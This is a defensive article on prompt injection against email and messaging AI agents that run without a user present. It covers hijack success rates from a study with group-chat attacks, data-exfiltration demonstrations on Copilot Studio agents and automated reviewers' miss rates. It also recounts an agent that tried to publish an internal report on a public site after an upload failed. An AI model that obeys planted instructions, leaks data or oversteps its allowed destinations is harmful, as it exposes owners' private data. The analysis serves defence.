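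Those participants took the warning as a sign that the system was well protected, but it was meant to make them check. A line such as "Recipients checked" in a send dialog could give the same impression. In the reply to the timber supplier, that line could be accurate about the address and still make the manager less likely to read the paragraph with the prices.

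## What checks a message when no user is present?

Every dialog described so far needs a user to answer it, but many assistants can now start work when no user is present. A message-triggered agent starts when an email or chat message arrives. Other agents run on a schedule or start when another program calls them.

Suppose the purchasing manager sets her assistant to answer suppliers' emails as they arrive. In the original example, the attacker's email sat in her mailbox until she asked for a reply about a delivery and the assistant found it. Now the email itself starts the assistant, at a time the attacker chooses, and the assistant's task is to answer it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company agents, automatic triggers can start an agent just as user prompts can, so Microsoft (2026) calls crafted input a primary way to steer an agent towards unsafe actions.

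### Skip the question, stop, or wait

When a send needs approval and no user is present, the software can skip the confirmation, abandon the task, or hold the message for someone who didn't see the task begin. In the leak-risk formula, skipping the confirmation makes *d* zero, so every successful hijack leaks data. Abandoning the task prevents the leak but also blocks all legitimate replies. If the software holds the message, the result depends on *a*, the chance that the later reviewer approves a bad message.

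Copilot Studio's documentation steers builders towards skipping confirmation. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, an agent that can't get the information it needs can't continue its session. Microsoft therefore tells builders who want an agent to run on its own to give each action credentials that work without user input. Once published, the agent reacts automatically every time its trigger fires, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*. Before they publish, builders see a warning about a different risk. The agent acts with the builder's own access, so other people may use it to reach data they shouldn't see. A Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio announced a preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that run with the end user's access instead.

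Ordinary troubleshooting can remove a pause for the user, as one builder's account shows. In *Copilot Studio Autonomous Agents*, Reshmee describes an agent that was supposed to record an incident for each incoming email and reply with the incident number. It stalled at "Waiting for user", first before creating the record and then before replying. Reshmee changed a setting on both tools to "Write the response with generative AI", and the agent then did everything by itself. The pause may never have been intended as a safety check, and a reply containing an incident number is fairly harmless. But a builder couldn't tell from the setting's name that it also determines whether a person sees the reply before it goes out.

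Mistral presents the choice to users more openly. Its assistant, Work, normally asks before it sends anything, so Mistral's *Schedule tasks* tells users to pre-authorise sending with "Always allow" if they want a scheduled task to finish without them. It also recommends limiting unattended runs to reading and summarising. Work's scheduled tasks start only at set times, so an attacker can't trigger one by sending an email, but a daily inbox task would still read that email.

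OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel. If sending a message requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. A user who misses the request may notice only that the task seems to have stopped, and OpenAI suggests checking for a pending approval in that case.

Companies can also build shared agents in ChatGPT. By default, these ask before every action that changes something in a connected app, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that a builder may be able to switch this to "Never ask". An agent placed in a Slack channel can respond to every message there. It has to use a shared account because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). Everyone in the channel may therefore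 be able to trigger actions through that account, including people who couldn't open its files themselves.

In Anthropic's cloud tasks for Claude Code, the automated reviewer mostly decides whether an action can proceed. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, there were no approval prompts during a run. According to the current version, runs normally start in Auto mode but can still stop for a person's approval if a rule requires it or the reviewer has blocked several actions. The prompt then stays in the run's session until someone opens the session.

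In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a scheduled task that needs a tool the user has set to "Always ask" may wait for an answer or finish without using the tool, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. The manager could find that the report on Monday's deliveries is complete but the email that was supposed to go with it was never sent.

A user who sets up a task to run while she is away agrees to the task, but not to any particular message it sends. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, Claude treats the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt can't count as approval for actions during the run. This helps against an attacker who claims that the user agreed to everything in advance. But a new task can use all of the user's connected services unless she removes some, and it sends messages under her name.

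### An agent in a group chat

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) give the clearest evidence of data leaving without anyone's approval. They ran OpenClaw on a real server, with working test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks against each of five models. Two of the attacks' five goals were to send private data to an outsider: a summary of the owner's recent email, and information about files related to the wallet.

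An attack counted as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also inspected evidence such as outgoing emails and transaction records.

| Where the planted instructions were | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% (all five models) | 100% |
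| Email | 50 | 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 20% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Document on the server | 50 | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% (GLM-5) |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% (four models) | 20% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (the other four) |

In the group chats, the attacker mentioned the agent by name and asked for what they wanted. The owner didn't have to start the exchange. All 75 of these attacks worked, including 30 aimed at private data. They worked even when the attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it outside the group.

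Better models didn't help here, because much of the fault lay in the software around them. OpenClaw labelled text from a tool, such as the contents of an email, as a tool result. But it labelled a message from anyone in the group chat as coming from the user, so a stranger's request looked to the model like the owner's. Group chat accounted for 15 of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted almost all other attacks.

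Labelling may not explain the whole gap between chat and email, because the chat attacks were plain requests while the email attacks used ten disguises. The email tests also began with the user asking the agent to check the latest five emails and reply, so they don't measure what happens when the attacker's email starts the agent. The tests used a March 2026 version of OpenClaw with its default setting, which lets anyone in a group address the agent.

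Other services label incoming text in different ways. When another program starts one of Anthropic's cloud tasks, the software marks any text the program supplies as untrusted data and adds an instruction that Claude should not follow commands in it unless the saved prompt allows this. Copilot Studio sends its agent a single message that can contain both event details and the builder's instructions. LivePI tested neither service, but its chat results give companies good reason to ask how an agent distinguishes a supplier's words from its owner's.

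### Demonstrations against Copilot Studio

Security companies have also extracted data from agents built in Copilot Studio. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes attacks on a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and Microsoft had promoted as a showcase. Zenity calls the result "full data exfiltration". In December 2025, Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* reported that a simple prompt injection had made an agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Both were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from real customers.

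A send confirmation doesn't suit agents like these well. If the customer is the only person in the conversation and is also the attacker, a confirmation shown there would let the attacker approve the leak. Someone on the company's side has to approve the message instead.

Tenable's attack also revealed no obvious bug to patch. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the attack to how the agent interpreted plain-language instructions, a problem made worse by overly broad permissions, rather than to faulty code in the platform. Correcting one agent's permissions would protect only that agent, not ones built later.

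Microsoft says its security product Defender monitors each agent tool call before it runs. Another control would let builders require a person's approval for chosen tools, such as sending email, regardless of the agent's instructions. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) still listed this control as in development on 1 September, with release planned for that month. The approval request would appear in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams. In the announcement, Microsoft doesn't explain who would receive the request when an incoming email had started the run.

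### Checking each tool call before it runs

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that scans incoming text for suspicious patterns and checks every tool call just before it runs, so it doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. Fixed rules allow the call, block it or hold it for a person, based on the tool, the details of the request and what has happened earlier in the session. The researchers added seven rules of their own to protect things such as the wallet's credentials.

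With GPT-5.3-Codex, 46 of the 169 attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it, even in the group chats. The defence interfered little with ordinary work. Across 123 harmless tasks, the rules held eight of the agent's 899 tool calls and blocked one. At most nine tasks (about 7%) were therefore interrupted, though an interruption matters more when nobody is around to answer.

The 0% result covers one model, and the researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind. They say it isn't a general claim of safety. The harmless tasks also made little use of the resources that the seven extra rules protected, so a company with more to protect should expect more interruptions.

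The result also counts an attack as intercepted when the rules only held the email for human review. The data would still leak if the owner later approved the email.

### Leaving a draft

When no user is present, the simplest option is to let the agent write the email but not send it. The manager would find a reply to the timber supplier in her drafts folder in the morning and could send it herself. The supplier would no longer get an answer overnight, which was the reason for setting up the agent, but the draft doesn't expire if she is late.

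A limit on sending messages is stronger when software enforces it. Anthropic lets an organisation allow Claude to search and summarise email but block it from sending any, and individual users can't override the block. One of OpenAI's sample scheduled tasks uses a calendar and Gmail to prepare briefs for the day's meetings, and its prompt tells ChatGPT to do this "without sending messages". That is only an instruction to the model, and a hijacked assistant with a working send tool could ignore it.

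A person still has to read each draft before sending it. The manager may assume that a folder of finished replies is ready to go and press Send on each without reading it. Drafts also protect data only if the agent has no other way to send it out, such as posting in a shared channel or uploading a file to a website.

### Limiting who can receive a message

A fixed list of permitted recipients can block messages when no user is present. In ChatGPT's company agents, a builder can restrict an email tool to addresses at one domain. The builder describes the limit in everyday language, and OpenAI's software turns it into a rule for the builder to review. If the furniture company permitted only fenwicktimber.example, the rule would stop every email copied to the lookalike domain, whereas the manager might miss the wrong letter in the address.

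The rule would not stop the agent from sending a paragraph of rival quotes to the real Fenwick. OpenAI also warns that such limits control what the agent can ask an app to do, not what the app returns. If a builder blocks the agent from searching email for the word "confidential", a permitted search might still return an email that contains it.

The most secure allowlist permits only addresses inside the company. This suits an agent that writes daily reports, but not one that answers new customers, whose addresses can't be listed in advance. Microsoft considers agents a significant risk when outside input can influence the emails they send. That includes a support agent that replies to anyone who writes in.

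### Replying only to the original sender

For a support desk, a natural compromise is to let the agent reply only to the person who wrote in. This prevents a planted instruction from adding a stranger or forwarding the thread. The software, not the agent, should fill in the recipient from the incoming message. It should ignore the optional "reply-to" field or treat it with suspicion, because a sender can use it to direct replies to a different address.

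Limiting replies to the original sender doesn't help when the attacker wrote the triggering email, because the reply then delivers the stolen data to the attacker. The rule helps mainly when a genuine sender's email contains text from somebody else, such as a forwarded message with planted instructions.

To protect the rival quotes from someone who writes in, the company has to limit what the agent can read. An agent that can read only the current conversation and a table of delivery dates has no quotes to reveal. It would also be less useful, because it couldn't look up an old agreement in another thread.

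Companies can also limit the reply's content. An agent like Reshmee's could insert an incident number into a fixed sentence that a person wrote in advance. This gives an attacker much less control over the reply than if the model composed it freely, but it only works for questions with a standard answer.

### Approving the message later

With deferred approval, a person still decides whether a message is sent, but does so later. For agents that operate a computer, Microsoft has a preview feature that emails a review request to a designated person. The email identifies the agent and the tool, gives a deadline and links to the agent's activity. The reviewer answers a confirmation request by typing Yes or No. If nobody responds by the deadline, the run stops, so a missed email leaves a reply unsent rather than letting it go out unchecked.

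This feature works only if the model triggers a confirmation request. Microsoft warns that these requests may not appear when a person would want them, and that people should not rely on them as a fail-safe. An enforced confirmation would avoid that weakness but not the delay.

A late reviewer also knows less than the manager did in the original example. The manager had asked for a delivery date a minute earlier and could compare the draft with her request. If she instead reviews twenty replies the next morning, she hasn't asked for any of them and may not have read the emails they answer. At eight seconds each, she would finish in under three minutes, but to judge a reply properly she would have to open the supplier's email first. Her standing instruction helps a little, because if it limits the agent to questions about deliveries, any mention of prices is out of place.

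Microsoft lets builders send some requests for information to several people, which makes a timely answer more likely, but not an informed one. A colleague covering for the manager may not know which prices she has agreed to discuss with Fenwick.

### How well do automated reviewers perform?

An automated reviewer can respond at any hour and doesn't get tired. Nearly all the detailed evidence about such reviewers comes from Anthropic's announcement of Auto mode as the default in Claude Code. Besides the experiment in which the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and human testers blocked 13.6%, the announcement reports three tests, all of which concern coding.

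In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks, including attempts to steal data, into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

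That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with others that Apollo withheld. On the withheld attacks, the stronger reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it started with the same 12% miss rate on these attacks, it would have ended at just under 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

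Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models, without Auto mode | 0.09% on average |
| Claude models, with Auto mode | None of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automated review | 5.83% |

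Zero successful attacks is a good result for Claude Code as a whole, but it is almost no evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models had already resisted nearly every attack by themselves. If the 0.09% is an average over three models with 720 attempts each, two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without the reviewer, so it had about two to stop. Even for the whole system, zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attempts weren't fully independent because each scenario was repeated ten times.

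OpenAI's figures are more informative about the effect of a reviewer, because more attacks succeeded against its model. The percentages correspond to 137 successes out of 720 with full access and 42 with automated review. If the reviewer accounts for the whole difference, it stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The two modes may differ in other ways, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and the test left out the protections built into each company's browser extension.

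These miss rates can replace the user in the leak-risk formula. If a reviewer checks every message and misses a share *m* of the harmful ones, then:

leak risk = *h* × *m*

In the earlier example, where *h* was 1%, a reviewer that missed 7% would leave a risk of 0.07%, and one that missed 31% would leave 0.31%, compared with about 0.46% for a dialog answered by people like Yan's participants. The 31% rate is probably more realistic, because it comes from attacks that had already fooled a model, and an email that fools the assistant may well fool a reviewer built from similar technology. But nobody has measured *m* for email, and it could be higher than 31%.

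### Why flagged sessions can mislead

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

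The percentages don't establish that Auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. They describe only sessions that the software had already flagged as suspicious, and the software may flag one kind of session more readily than the other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm. The safety systems flag all 24 in each mode, but they flag 1,000 sessions overall in Auto mode and 381 in manual mode. Serious harm then appears in 2.4% of flagged Auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual ones, although the two modes are equally dangerous. The real difference could also be larger than the reported one. Settling this would require a random sample of all sessions, or at least the number of sessions flagged and not flagged in each mode.

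People also choose their mode. Someone about to change a live database may turn on manual approval because the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison still has some value because it covers real work and Anthropic found the same pattern at every level of severity it tested. It is not strong evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the experiment on testers.

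### What a reviewer can't see

All these results come from Anthropic or from companies it worked with. Willison, who asked for independent confirmation, describes an attack that he doubts any version of Auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing, and the helper steals the data. A reviewer would see a routine set-up step, because the theft is hidden inside the program. LivePI's code repositories hid their attacks in much the same way, and 18 of the 20 succeeded against an undefended agent. An email reviewer would have the same trouble with an attachment it didn't open.

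When a reviewer does have the relevant facts, it can stop leaks that involve no attacker. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this and left the decision to the user. Anthropic has since given the reviewer explicit rules about which information is sensitive and where it may go, and intends it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

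Blocking can also delay work. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May had included at least one refusal by the reviewer. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but doesn't report how many of the refusals were mistakes. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, so an overnight run waits until morning.

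An email reviewer would need to know who Fenwick's rivals are and what the manager has agreed to share. The saved task could include some of this. If the task were "Answer suppliers' questions about delivery dates, and don't mention prices" rather than "Deal with supplier email", the reviewer could check a draft against it without having to guess. That instruction would rule out both the list of quotes and the half-sentence about oak being 6% more expensive.
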